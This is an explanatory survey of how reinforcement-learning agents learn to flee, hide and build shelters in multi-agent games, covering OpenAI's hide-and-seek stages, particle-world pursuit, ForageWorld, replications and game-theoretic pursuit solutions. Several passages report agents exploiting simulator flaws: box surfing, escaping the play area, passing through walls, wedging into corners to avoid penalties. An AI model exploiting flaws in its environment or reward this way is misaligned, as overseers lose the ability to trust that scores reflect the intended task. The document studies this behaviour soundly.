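# How reinforcement-learning agents learn to hide and evade in simple multi-agent environments

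## Games, agents and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, takes actions in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. For about a decade, researchers have put agents into simulated games of pursuit, hide-and-seek and foraging. The pursued agents learn to run and take cover, and in some games they build shelters or move in flocks. Often nobody programmed these behaviours or rewarded them directly. Most of the central experiments date from 2019 to 2024, and machine learning, game theory and ecology each offer an explanation of the results.

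### How an agent learns

At each time step, the agent receives an observation, a list of numbers such as its own position and the direction of a pursuer. Its policy is a function, in most of this work a neural network, that uses what the agent observes and remembers to assign a probability to each available action. The agent draws an action from these probabilities, the environment moves to its next state, and the agent receives a reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as a policy that maximises cumulative reward over the long term, which can mean accepting a worse reward now.

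Researchers call that cumulative quantity the return. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) defines it as R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less.

Discounting gives prey a reason to delay capture. In a very small game from *Smart Walkers in Discrete Space* (2026), a predator called Alice scores +1 when she meets a prey called Bob, and Bob scores −1. The discount factor, γ, is 0.8, which represents time pressure. If Alice catches Bob once, at step 2, his return is −0.8², or −0.64. If she catches him at step 10, it is about −0.11. Bob gets no reward for fleeing itself, but each step of delay cuts his loss by a fifth, so he benefits from running even if Alice will eventually catch him. If γ were 1, a late capture would lower his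 return as much as an early one.

Both walkers start by moving at random. Training then makes actions that led to higher returns more likely and other actions less likely, and both policies become less random. Many methods add a second network, the critic, which estimates the return from a given situation so the algorithm can compare an action's result with that estimate. An agent that learns only this way must try a useful action by chance before training can reinforce it.

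### When the other agents learn too

When an opponent learns during training, the same move in the same position no longer leads to the same spread of outcomes, as it would against a fixed opponent. For example, a prey that has learned that pursuers overshoot on sharp turns will lose that advantage when the pursuers learn to brake. Its stored experience then describes how the pursuers used to behave. Lowe and colleagues call the environment non-stationary from each agent's point of view.

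They also point out that an agent's reward is a noisy signal of whether its own action was good, because the reward depends on what every agent did. In their simplest example, N agents each choose between two actions and earn a reward only if all choose the same one. The probability that a single sample pushes the policy in the right direction is then proportional to 0.5^N.

Their remedy gives each agent a critic that sees the observations and actions of all agents during training, while the agent's policy uses only its own observations. In their predator-prey game, predators trained this way hit prey trained by a standard single-agent method 16.1 times per episode (one play of the game). When the methods were swapped, predators hit prey 10.3 times per episode. How elusive prey look therefore depends partly on the algorithms used to train both sides, so a report that evasion "appeared" or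 failed to appear may partly reflect the choice of algorithms.

When two sides learn at once, their scores also don't settle as a single learner's usually do. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) describes a back-and-forth in the same game, in which the predators learn to cooperate and their scores rise, then the prey learns to dodge and the predators' scores drop again. A side can therefore be learning a good deal even while its score is flat or falling.

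Many of these experiments use self-play, in which agents learn against current or past copies of the learning policies, so the opposition improves as they do. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), the OpenAI paper that made hide-and-seek a standard example, describes self-play as a natural curriculum because the opponents are always at an appropriate level. Self-play also risks producing a policy that fits its training opponents so closely that it fails when they change strategy, as Lowe and colleagues had already noted.

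### Three kinds of game

The simplest kind of game is pursuit. Lowe and colleagues introduced the most widely used example in 2017, in a flat "particle world" where agents are self-propelled discs. In the current version, the Farama Foundation's *Simple Tag*, three slower pursuers chase one faster evader around two round obstacles for 25 steps. At each step, an agent can stay still or move in one of four directions. A collision gives the pursuers +10 and the evader −10. Because a faster evader could escape by leaving the area, it is also penalized for approaching the edge. This penalty rises from zero to a maximum of 10, the same as the penalty for one collision.

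Researchers still use this game, though not always with the same reward. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the prey gets +1 for touching exactly one predator and −1 for touching several at once. A good policy in this version approaches a lone predator and avoids a group, so one has to check the reward to know how an agent labelled "prey" should behave.

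In standard Simple Tag the evader can't hide, because obstacles block movement but not sight, and every agent observes the others' positions by default. Hiding requires partial observability, meaning that an agent sees only part of the world, and the pursuer must be the one with the limited view. In work by Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues, the prey sees only what lies within a distance of 0.5, but the predators always know where it is, so it still can't hide.

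Unlike Simple Tag, hide-and-seek games limit what agents can see. In Baker and colleagues' version, an agent's policy receives no information about objects or agents that are behind a wall or outside a 135-degree cone in front of the agent. *A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine (HASE) for Multi-Agent Operations* (Flavin and Sen, 2026) describes a simulator built for search problems such as rescue. It reads its maps from image files and gives each tile an altitude and a rule for who may cross it. Up to 20 seekers see along lines of sight, and those on the ground see further from higher ground. The hiders can stay put, move at random or act as adversaries. The engine runs more than 33 million steps per second with one agent on a 16-core desktop processor, which helps because reinforcement learning needs many trials. But the rewards Flavin and Sen describe go to searchers,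 for exploring new tiles and for finding and "saving" people, and they report training only cooperating seekers. Agents could learn to hide in this simulator, but Flavin and Sen have not yet shown that they do.

Foraging under threat is the third kind. ForageWorld, by Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, drops an agent into a new 96-by-96 arena each episode and shows it a window of 9 by 11 cells, about 1% of the whole. It has to find cows to eat and water to drink, and to sleep when tired, which leaves it unable to move. Predators turn up near the food and chase the agent when they have it in sight. They are part of the environment and do not learn. The reward at each step is

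0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)),

where sign is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. An agent with all four above 5 gets 0.5, and each one that falls below costs it 0.2. (The paper describes the reward as positive only when all four are above the threshold, but by the formula an agent with three out of four still earns 0.3.) No term concerns predators. They can affect the score only through the four variables, health above all.

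These toy environments are small worlds with few actions and one fixed reward. An observation in Simple Tag is 14 or 16 numbers long. ForageWorld is far richer, but its reward still fits on one line. This simplicity is much of the environments' appeal, because anyone can see exactly what an agent earned points for. But the agent's behaviour may depend on features with no counterpart outside the game, such as a penalised edge or a pursuer that forgets whatever it can't see.

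### Rewarded and instrumental hiding

The published reward functions for Baker and colleagues' hiders and for the prey in the Farama Foundation's *Simple World Comm* show why it matters what agents earn points for. *Simple World Comm* is related to Simple Tag but adds food and "forests" that conceal any agent inside. According to the Foundation, it is the only particle-world game in which an agent can be temporarily hidden.

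| Event | Hiders in hide-and-seek | Prey in Simple World Comm |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the pursuers' sight | +1 per step if all hiders are hidden | nothing |
| In the pursuers' sight | −1 per step if a seeker sees any hider | nothing |
| Collision with a pursuer | nothing | −5 |
| Food | no food in the game | +2 per contact, minus 0.05 × distance to the nearest food |
| Leaving the play area | −10 | minus 2 × the edge penalty |

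This is rewarded hiding, because the hiders' reward depends directly on whether they are hidden. If a hider moves behind a wall by accident while its teammates are also out of view, the team's reward changes from −1 to +1 in that step, which provides an immediate training signal. The reward can be much smaller and the behavior still counts as rewarded hiding. In *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023), hiders receive 0.001 for every frame in which they are hidden. In both games, the designers chose hiding as the objective, and the agents learn how to achieve it.

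Prey in Simple World Comm get no reward for entering a forest. Hiding helps them only by preventing later collisions, and in the meantime it lowers their reward. A prey that waits for 20 steps at a distance of 1 from the nearest food loses 20 × 0.05 = 1 point compared with standing at the food. Ignoring discounting and missed food, the wait is worthwhile only if it lowers the expected number of collisions by more than 0.2. The prey must learn this difference from noisy returns while the pursuers are also changing. One pursuer, the leader, sees the prey at all times and can signal to the others, so the value of hiding in a forest depends on how well the pursuers have learned to communicate.

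Hiding is instrumental when it earns no reward itself but helps the agent avoid capture or survive. Only in this case is hiding itself something the agent discovers. If trained prey go into the forest, they have learned a link between concealment and safety that is not in the reward function.

The rules of Simple World Comm show only that agents could discover this. In ForageWorld, Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that trained agents typically sleep in corners, which reduces contact with predators. The formula above has no term for corners, but a corner might help by blocking a predator's view or by leaving fewer sides open to attack. The observation alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

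A single game can mix both kinds of learning. Baker and colleagues' hiders earn points for being out of sight but none for moving boxes, so building a shelter from boxes is a means of earning points.

### What "emergent" means

Researchers in this field call a behaviour emergent when it is neither directly rewarded nor programmed, but agents learn it in training because it raises the return. Baker and colleagues call their agents' handling of objects emergent because nothing in the reward directly encouraged it. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a newer case with more realistic physics, in which a simulated flying pursuer with a net chases an evader through an arena of 8 by 8 by 5 metres. The evader learned sudden stops, sharp turns and feints. The pursuer learned to turn so that the net faced the evader, although the reward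 did not enforce this.

Whether a behaviour is emergent in this sense depends on the reward function. Staying out of sight is not emergent in Baker and colleagues' game, but it would be in Simple World Comm. Designers still influence emergent behaviour, for example by adding forests or movable boxes. Emergent behaviour also need not be surprising. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes of learning systems that astonished the people who built them, but the evader in Simple Tag runs away as expected. Its running is still emergent, because the game penalises it only for collisions and for getting too close to the edge.

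What the agent knew beforehand also matters. *AgentGarten* (2026) repeats hide-and-seek with a pretrained agent that can reason about what happened and revise how it acts. Such an agent may already know what a ramp is for, so its use of one is weaker evidence about what competition and reward can produce by themselves. *AgentGarten* also cautions that its training figures and those from 2019 belong to different learning paradigms.

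### Three accounts and two readings

Researchers explain in different ways why agents learn to flee and hide. One explanation is that competing agents keep creating new problems for each other as they improve, a sequence known as an autocurriculum. Game theorists treat evasion as good play, either as a best response to a given opponent or as part of an equilibrium, where no player gains by changing its strategy alone. Ecologists look to the pressures on real prey, which must feed while avoiding predators and may find safety in a refuge or a group.

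There are two main explanations for what happens inside a trained agent when it hides. The agent may be pursuing a goal, in which case it would act differently if hiding stopped working. Or hiding may be a learned response, an action that past reward has linked to a cue such as an approaching shape.

Each of the accounts is compatible with either reading. A long arms race between learning agents could produce prey that merely turn away from whatever comes near, and prey trained against a predator that never learns could come to act on the consequences they expect.

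## Hide-and-seek: competition as the source of new strategies

### The autocurriculum view

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), by Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, argues that competition can produce new behaviour. An agent that has solved its environment has nothing left to learn, so researchers who want cleverer agents have to keep building new environments, which is slow work, much like designing video games. They call this shortage of problems "the problem problem".

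They illustrate this with a one-player version of the board game Go. A lone player who places black stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround as much territory as possible will find that the best plan is a line of stones around the edge, and will then have nothing more to discover. With a second player placing white stones, the same board gives a game that people have studied for millennia, because each player's good moves now depend on what the other has learned to do.

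The manifesto defines a challenge as a change in how well one policy does compared with the alternatives. If prey learn to dodge, charging straight at them becomes less effective, so the predator faces a challenge. Researchers normally arrange a curriculum, or sequence of challenges, by hand. In an autocurriculum, the learners produce the sequence themselves by adapting to one another.

Blocking a doorway is a strategic choice, but carrying it out takes dozens of small pushes and turns in the right order, which Leibo and colleagues call an implementation policy. When the seekers change strategy, the hiders' best response (the strategy that does best against the seekers' new strategy) may change too, and the hiders must then learn a new sequence of movements to carry it out.

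Competition may also help agents find complex behaviours, which they are less likely to discover by chance than simple ones. The usual remedy is to make agents spend some of their time on actions that currently look poor. Leibo and colleagues argue that competing agents can do without this, through what they call exploration by exploitation. Each agent keeps doing what has worked best so far, but its opponents keep changing what happens next, so it still ends up in unfamiliar situations.

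Self-play also helps by giving agents evenly matched opponents. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, point out that a beginner trained only against a grandmaster would never win, and so would never receive a reward to learn from. Almost any decent strategy sometimes wins against another beginner and earns that reward.

Leibo and colleagues did not claim that every contest works like this. In games like rock-paper-scissors, learners can cycle through the same few strategies forever, and in games with few possible strategies, they expected play to approach an equilibrium. They answered "Perhaps not" when they asked whether autocurricula would generate enough variety to solve the problem problem.

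### The 2019 experiment

Baker and colleagues published their hide-and-seek experiment later that year and described the results as an autocurriculum. Researchers had studied competing agents in simulated physical worlds before (Karl Sims evolved competing virtual creatures in 1994), but this experiment gave the agents loose objects to use and a great deal of practice.

The game takes place in a simulated play area 18 metres square. Each episode has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them long. The positions of the walls and rooms change every episode. An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96 steps (40%), the seekers can't move and neither team gets a reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets +1 if all the hiders are hidden and −1 if a seeker can see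 any of them, and the seekers get the opposite.

Agents observe the position, velocity and size of whatever is in view, readings from 30 range sensors arranged in a circle around them, and how much preparation time is left. At each step an agent can push itself in any direction along the ground, turn, grab the object in front of it, and lock it in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Copies of a single network with memory and 1.6 million parameters control every hider and seeker, each acting on its own agent's observations. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent a separate network, the same strategies appeared but required more experience.

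The training method was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. For each action an agent took, PPO computes the ratio *l* of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. It then adjusts the network to maximise the average of

min( *l* × A, clip(*l*, 0.8, 1.2) × A ),

where "clip" keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. A, the advantage, estimates how much better the action was than the policy's average action in that situation. Once a good action has become 1.2 times as likely, making it likelier still brings no further gain in that update, so one lucky game can't rewrite the policy.

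The advantage is harder to estimate here than in a chase. A hider that pushes a box into a doorway at step 10 earns nothing for it until more than 80 steps later. The algorithm computes

A = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …,

where each δ is a surprise: the reward at that step plus the critic's discounted forecast for the next one, minus its forecast for the current one. With the published settings (γ = 0.998, λ = 0.95), a surprise 86 steps after an action gets a weight of about 1%. The push therefore earns hardly any credit from the eventual reward. It earns credit mainly if the critic's forecast rises as soon as the box blocks the door.

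This may explain why the critic mattered so much. Like Lowe and colleagues, Baker and colleagues gave the critic information that the policy lacked, namely the complete state of the game. When they restricted the critic to the agent's own view and used the same amount of computation, the seekers learned to use ramps, but the hiders never learned to defend against them, even though the two teams were still competing.

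### Six stages

Three independent training runs went through the same sequence. The researchers tracked it by measuring how far agents moved boxes and ramps and counting how many objects they locked.

At first, hiders run and seekers chase, both crudely. The hiders have the harder task because all of them must stay out of view, while a seeker needs a clear line of sight to only one. After about 25 million episodes, hiders start using the preparation phase to drag boxes together or against walls and lock them in place. The seekers can't unlock these boxes, so chasing doesn't help them when the hiders are inside a closed fort.

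The seekers took another 75 million episodes to learn to drag a ramp up to the fort, climb it and drop inside. The delay is understandable, because a ramp helps only after a seeker has fetched it, lined it up with the wall and gone over, and none of those steps is rewarded on its own. Some 10 million episodes later, the hiders responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building. They probably learned this faster because they could already move and lock boxes.

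Baker and colleagues thought the game was over at this point, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But after about 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort, which the researchers call box surfing. It works because the simulator lets an agent move itself whether or not it is touching the ground, and if the agent is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. Since seekers could now surf on any unlocked box, the hiders learned to lock all of them before building their shelter.

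This last defence only partly worked. The hiders' average reward kept falling after they had learned it, probably because small teams ran out of time. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three 36% more.

The order of events supports the autocurriculum view. Climbing a ramp has little use until there is a fort to get into, and locking ramps away has little use until seekers climb them. A simpler version of the game, which has one room with one or two doors, two boxes and a single ramp that nobody can lock, provides further evidence. Hiders there faced the same threat from the ramp but could not use the same defence, so they pulled the ramp into the room with them and then blocked the doors. Pressure from the seekers seems to have created the problem, and the hiders' solution depended on the objects available.

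It is hard to say how much the whole sequence mattered, because nobody trained new seekers against fixed, expert fort-builders. Both sides keep learning in every variation of the game that Baker and colleagues report. If new seekers learned to use ramps just as quickly against fixed opponents, the history of competition would matter much less than the fort itself. A failure to ever learn this would support the claim that agents need a series of opponents at their own level.

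### Paying agents to hide

The agents are rewarded for hiding, so the experiment can't explain why they hide at all. This doesn't affect Baker and colleagues' claim, which is about the means the agents use (forts, ramps and locks), but it does undermine a more general claim that competition teaches agents to conceal themselves.

In one variant of the game, hiders could also earn points by eating food, but only while the whole team was hidden. They learned to build their forts around the food. When each pellet disappeared after being eaten and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square, the hiders needed a fort that enclosed the whole square. They learned to build one after 15 billion samples of experience when the square was one-sixth as wide as the play area, and after 45 billion when it was one-fifth as wide. When it was one-quarter as wide, they did not learn this better strategy,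 and instead ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

Another variant removed the reward for hiding. Seekers scored 3 points for each of 50 food pellets they collected, and hiders lost the same amount. Only the hiders could move during the first half of the episode. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a big fort around the food. Instead, after about 70 billion samples, the hiders learned to shove the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with long boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, ready to bring a box.

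Competition again produced tool use and teamwork that nobody had rewarded directly, but the agents called hiders did not hide, because being seen carried no penalty. Only a game in which hiding helps agents achieve another goal could show whether concealment emerges by itself.

### Flaws in the simulator and a limit on strategies

Baker and colleagues list box surfing both as the fifth stage and as an example of agents exploiting small inaccuracies in the design of the environment. Some hiders also exploited the environment by running out of the play area while shielding themselves with boxes, and agents took advantage of errors in the simulated physics.

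Without surfing and the defence against it, four stages remain: chasing, forts, ramps and ramp defence. The one-room game and the game with fixed food produced the same four. In its 2019 announcement of the work, OpenAI said of some strategies that "we did not know our environment supported" them. Surfing is therefore good evidence that competing learners will find whatever the rules allow, but it does little to show that competition leads to skills people would recognise as useful in a physical world, because nobody can ride a box by pulling on it from above.

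Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy space is "inherently bounded" and that their game will probably not go beyond six stages, though they had also expected it to stop at four. They made much the same criticism of training a single agent on a fixed task, because the agent has little left to learn once it has solved the task. Adding opponents raised that limit considerably. They hope a richer world would raise it indefinitely, but six stages in one game can't show whether it would.

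By 2024 some of the view's proponents, including Leibo, had become more cautious. In their article, Duéñez-Guzmán, Leibo and colleagues argue that arms races alone yield only limited innovation. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, they write, the range of policies shrinks as the players improve, until only a few strategies remain, which beat one another in a cycle. The agents then stop having new experiences. The researchers put more hope in games with more players and relationships, where cooperation also matters. They say that current multi-agent algorithms "still fail at compounding innovation", in which new innovations keep building on earlier ones.

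Hide-and-seek is close to the case they worry about. It has several players, but the two teams' rewards are opposite, apart from the penalty for leaving the play area.

### Scale and variety

In Baker and colleagues' main comparison of training scale, the default model needed 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion steps, to learn ramp defence. This took 34 hours on a large computing system running many games at once. In their account of the stages, they give a rounded figure nearer 110 million episodes.

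The batch size, the amount of experience averaged in each small update, had to be large. The default was 64,000 chunks of ten steps. Halving it barely changed the number of episodes needed, though training took longer. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, training never reached ramp defence. One plausible reason is that agents rarely use tools to their advantage by accident, so in a small batch the noise from other experience obscures their effect. A researcher with a smaller computer might have run the same game and concluded that competition teaches agents only to run around.

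Variety between episodes mattered too. The researchers held the batch size constant and made the game more uniform:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
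| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2 (boxes as movable shields) |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 (boxes as movable shields) |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

The table supports a narrower conclusion than Baker and colleagues' claim that randomization helps the stages to emerge. As long as there were random walls, no stages disappeared when the teams were cut to one agent each and the number and shape of the boxes were fixed. Stages began to disappear when the walls were removed. Removing walls makes the episodes more alike, but it also takes away building material, because a hider who can use an existing wall needs fewer boxes to close a fort. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of less variety from that of less material.

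The rows with movable shields are more informative about competition. Hiders in those games carried boxes around as cover instead of building fixed forts, and the seekers never went on to use ramps. That fits the autocurriculum view well, since a ramp is little help against a hider that can move its cover. In the last row, with everything fixed, the progression also stopped at two stages, but the researchers don't mention shields there. If those hiders built ordinary forts, the seekers had good reason to learn to use ramps and still didn't. In that case, pressure from an opponent would be necessary for the next step but not sufficient.

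Small changes to the rules, such as requiring fewer long boxes or giving each agent its own lock instead of one shared with teammates, could also greatly increase the amount of training experience the agents needed.

### Curiosity in place of an opponent

If opponents matter because they lead agents into new situations, rewarding novelty directly might have the same effect. Baker and colleagues tested this with intrinsic motivation, a family of methods that reward an agent for exploring. In the simplest version, the agent's reward is 0.1/√N, where N is the number of times it has visited the current state, including this visit, so the first visit earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01.

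The result of counting states depended on what a state included. When it included only the two-dimensional positions of the boxes, a single agent moved around a great deal and pushed the boxes far. When it also included rotation and velocity, the agent moved the boxes less. With one to three agents and the full set of observations, box movement dropped substantially. The more numbers a state contains, the more easily an agent can produce a new combination of them without doing anything interesting. A more advanced method, random network distillation, rewards an agent for observations on which one network fails to predict the output of another, fixed network. With the full observations, it did slightly better than counting.

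Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that competition scales better to complex worlds, since the designer of a curiosity reward has to choose by hand which features matter. That is a fair point, but hide-and-seek needed design too, because someone had to decide that agents would compete over visibility and add objects that block sight. The comparison is also rough, because it uses movement as a stand-in for meaningful interaction. By this measure, a hider that locks a well-placed box after one short push might look less capable than a curious agent that constantly pushes boxes around.

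### Five tests of what the agents had learned

Baker and colleagues built five tasks from the same kinds of objects to test whether a long sequence of strategies leaves agents with general abilities or with routines for one game. They compared agents trained in hide-and-seek with agents trained on the counting reward and agents that started from scratch. In four of the tasks, the researchers reset the last layer of the agents' networks and then let the agents continue learning.

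The counting task tested memory for hidden things. An agent fixed in place watches six boxes move left or right until they vanish behind walls, and later has to report how many went each way. For this task, the researchers froze the network and trained only a small readout on its memory, so the score reflects what the memory already held. Hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than agents trained on the counting reward, even though hide-and-seek also involves things out of sight.

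Two tasks required navigation. In "lock and return", an agent must find a box among six rooms, lock it, and return to where it started. In "sequential lock", it must lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms without doors. Hide-and-seek training gave a small advantage in both.

The other two tasks were about building. Hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than agents starting from scratch at placing boxes on marked sites. They learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly and ended with the same score, even though they had already built shelters over hundreds of millions of episodes.

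Baker and colleagues suggest that the network's skills are entangled and hard to reuse. On this account, agents carried a way of processing observations into the successful tasks, not a skill such as "enclose this space". Results from the separate stages also support this view. On lock and return, scores rose steadily from stage to stage, ending 20% higher than in the first. But on the building tasks, agents from the first stage, which involved chasing and no tool use, did about as well as later ones. These first-stage agents were also exceptionally good at counting hidden boxes, an ability that later training removed.

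These tests used three training runs each (six for the marked sites), and most of the differences were small. The results still weaken the idea that each stage builds on what the agent learned in the last. Strategies in the game do build on each other, as when seekers use ramps to get into forts, but the network doesn't seem to have stored "how to build" in a form it could use for a slightly different task.

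When the researchers ran hide-and-seek with more hiders, ramps or boxes than in training, the hiders' reward fell only gradually. The policies could therefore handle modest changes to the game, but this result doesn't show whether the agents would pursue the same goal in a less familiar setting. If they pursued a different goal, that would be goal misgeneralization.

### Flying agents and hand-made lessons

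*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) tries to reproduce the 2019 strategies with agents that can fly. Flying agents don't need ramps, so the hiders get windows and doorways to close, with one movable prop for each opening. The paper reports chasing after 1.6 million steps and fort building after 2.3 million, and presents the fort result as far faster than the original's 25 million.

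The comparison mixes units, because the 2019 figure counts episodes rather than steps. At 240 steps each, 25 million episodes come to about 6 billion steps. With this correction, the replication looks even faster, by a factor of roughly 2,600, but the agents in the two experiments had very different tasks. The flying hiders earned a reward for closing a door or window. The researchers also designed four levels of increasing difficulty for them, and an episode ended as soon as an agent carried out the next strategy on the list. These are reasonable ways to teach an agent to build a fort, but they remove most of what made the original result interesting, because the original agents built forts without being told to.

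When the researchers dropped the levels, hiders trained for 3.3 million steps learned only to run away. This is weak evidence against autocurricula, because 3.3 million steps is only about a thousand full-length episodes, and the 2019 hiders needed 25 million. The experiment also has no real counterpart to the later stages of the 2019 work. Seekers faced fort-building hiders only in a second phase of training, during which the seekers' reward fell steeply. The researchers count seekers flying up or down through a window as "ramp use", although the seekers had flown from the start.

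The one result the replication reproduced without help was that agents found weaknesses in their simulator, which was unrelated to the one from 2019. Seekers passed through walls after high-speed collisions, and hiders wedged themselves into corners to avoid a collision penalty.

### A rerun with a pretrained model

In October 2026, *AgentGarten* used a pretrained agent based on OpenAI's large model GPT-6 Astra to play hide-and-seek. One hider prepares the scene and then hands control to one seeker. Each player sees only first-person images, which a video model generates from the simulated geometry, and never receives coordinates. Each acts by writing short Python programs, watching what they do, and writing more.

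Each role has a "playbook", a folder of short text notes that starts empty. After every round of five games, the agent reviews its programs and the images it saw, works out what went wrong and adds lessons for the next round. Hiders used panels to build a shelter by round 4 (at most 20 games), and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10 (at most 50 games). In one game, a seeker's leap fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

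Those numbers are far smaller than 25 million and 100 million episodes, and the abstract reports a "substantial gain in learning efficiency" over conventional reinforcement learning. The discussion of the results is more careful. It does not treat the figures as a ratio, because the 2019 agents began with random networks, while GPT-6 Astra only had to learn how to apply what it knew with these controls. The model's task was harder in another respect, because the 2019 agents received exact positions for everything in view. A count of games also leaves out the training that produced the model.

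Shelters again came before ramps, as the autocurriculum view predicts, but this order doesn't show that the opponent mattered. A model that has read about walls and ramps might try them in that order against any opponent, or none. *AgentGarten* also ran the same cycle of play and note-taking for four rounds in other worlds, including some with no opponent. In one of these, an agent driving a wheel loader had to clear and deliver rocks within a time limit. It scored 30 out of 100 in the first round, 0 in the second, 30 in the third and 90.9 in the fourth. The scores are noisy because each round was a single game, but they suggest that an agent of this kind can improve a good deal by reviewing its own mistakes, even without an opponent.

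## Game theory: evasion and hiding as optimal play

Game theorists use the rules of a game, including the players' speeds, sight lines and rewards, to work out the best each side can do. They pay little attention to how the players learned the game, and treat a trained agent's behaviour as an approximation to that solution. On this account, hiders build forts because a closed fort is the best reply to seekers who can't climb, and any capable learner with enough practice would build one, with or without an arms race. Mathematicians have solved some simple games exactly, so in principle researchers can measure how far a trained evader's play is from optimal.

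### Best responses and equilibria

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan for playing a game, and a trained agent's strategy is its policy. A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent, and finding one is a problem for a single learner. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia, 2020) points out that the game reduces to one-sided optimal control once every other player's behaviour is given. The predators in ForageWorld never learn, for example, so training there can at most find a best response to those particular predators.

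If one side's gain is exactly the other's loss (a zero-sum game), an equilibrium, where no player gains by changing its strategy alone, is also called a saddle point. Let T(P, E) be the time until capture when the pursuer uses strategy P and the evader uses E. The pair P\*, E\* is a saddle point if

T(P\*, E) ≤ T(P\*, E\*) ≤ T(P, E\*)

for every other P and E. No evader lasts longer than E\* against P\*, and no pursuer catches E\* sooner than P\* does. The quantity in the middle is the value of the game.

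The right-hand inequality is a guarantee for the evader. If training has reached an equilibrium, the evader should do at least as well against any unfamiliar pursuer as against the one it trained with. A best response carries no such guarantee. Exploitability measures this weakness as the amount a best-responding opponent gains against a strategy beyond what it would get at equilibrium. However, an equilibrium strategy can pass up easy wins against a weak opponent. Biologists use the same concepts when they ask how long prey should wait in a refuge, or whether flocking is an equilibrium.

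### Isaacs's theory of the chase

The mathematician Rufus Isaacs developed the theory of pursuit at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s and published it in 1965 as *Differential Games*. In a differential game the players steer continuously, and equations describe how fast they can move and turn. Isaacs asked whether the pursuer can force a capture (a "game of kind") and, if so, how long the capture takes when both sides play well (a "game of degree").

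The main tool for timing a capture is the value function, V. For each state of the game, meaning the players' positions and headings, V is the time left until capture under optimal play by both sides. Wherever V is smooth it satisfies

min over the pursuer's moves, max over the evader's moves, of dV/dt = −1,

with V = 0 at capture. In words, each second of best play by both sides leaves one second less to go. A player who knows V can choose a move from it directly: the pursuer steers so that V falls as fast as possible and the evader so that it falls as slowly as possible. The critic in reinforcement learning makes a similar forecast, but for the agents' current policies, which may be far from optimal.

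The simplest chase takes place on an open plane between two players who can turn instantly. The pursuer has speed v_P, the evader has a lower speed v_E, and they start a distance d apart. If the evader runs directly away, after t seconds it is d + v_E·t from the pursuer's starting point. The pursuer has covered at most v_P·t, so capture takes at least d/(v_P − v_E) seconds. If the pursuer always heads straight for the evader, the gap shrinks by at least v_P − v_E every second, so capture takes at most d/(v_P − v_E) seconds. The two bounds are equal, so straight flight and straight pursuit form a saddle point. With a lead of 10 metres and speeds of 5 and 4 metres per second, the evader lasts 10 seconds, and any zigzag would shorten that time.

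In game theory, prey in the open should run directly away from a faster pursuer that turns as well as they do. A trained agent that did this would be weak evidence for the game-theoretic account, because almost any account of evasion predicts running away. The game-theoretic predictions are more distinctive in games where simply running away is a mistake.

### The homicidal chauffeur

In Isaacs's "homicidal chauffeur" game, a driver tries to run over a pedestrian. The car is faster but has a minimum turning radius R, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly. The car would catch a pedestrian who ran straight ahead of it, so the pedestrian does better to wait until it is close and then run sideways. The car can't turn tightly enough to reach a pedestrian inside its turning circle, so the driver has to go past, drive away and line up again. The pedestrian's best move can then be to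 run after the car, which delays the next attack.

Isaacs found the exact condition for dodging to fail. Let γ be the pedestrian's speed divided by the car's, and let ℓ be the distance at which the driver scores a hit. The driver can force a capture from every starting position if

ℓ/R > √(1 − γ²) + γ·arcsin γ − 1.

In the borderline case, the pedestrian runs at right angles to the car's original heading while the car turns as sharply as it can and only just makes contact. For a pedestrian half as fast as the car, the right-hand side is about 0.128. If the car's turning circle has a radius of 10 metres, this pedestrian can evade capture forever if the car must come within 1.2 metres to capture them, but not if 1.4 metres is close enough.

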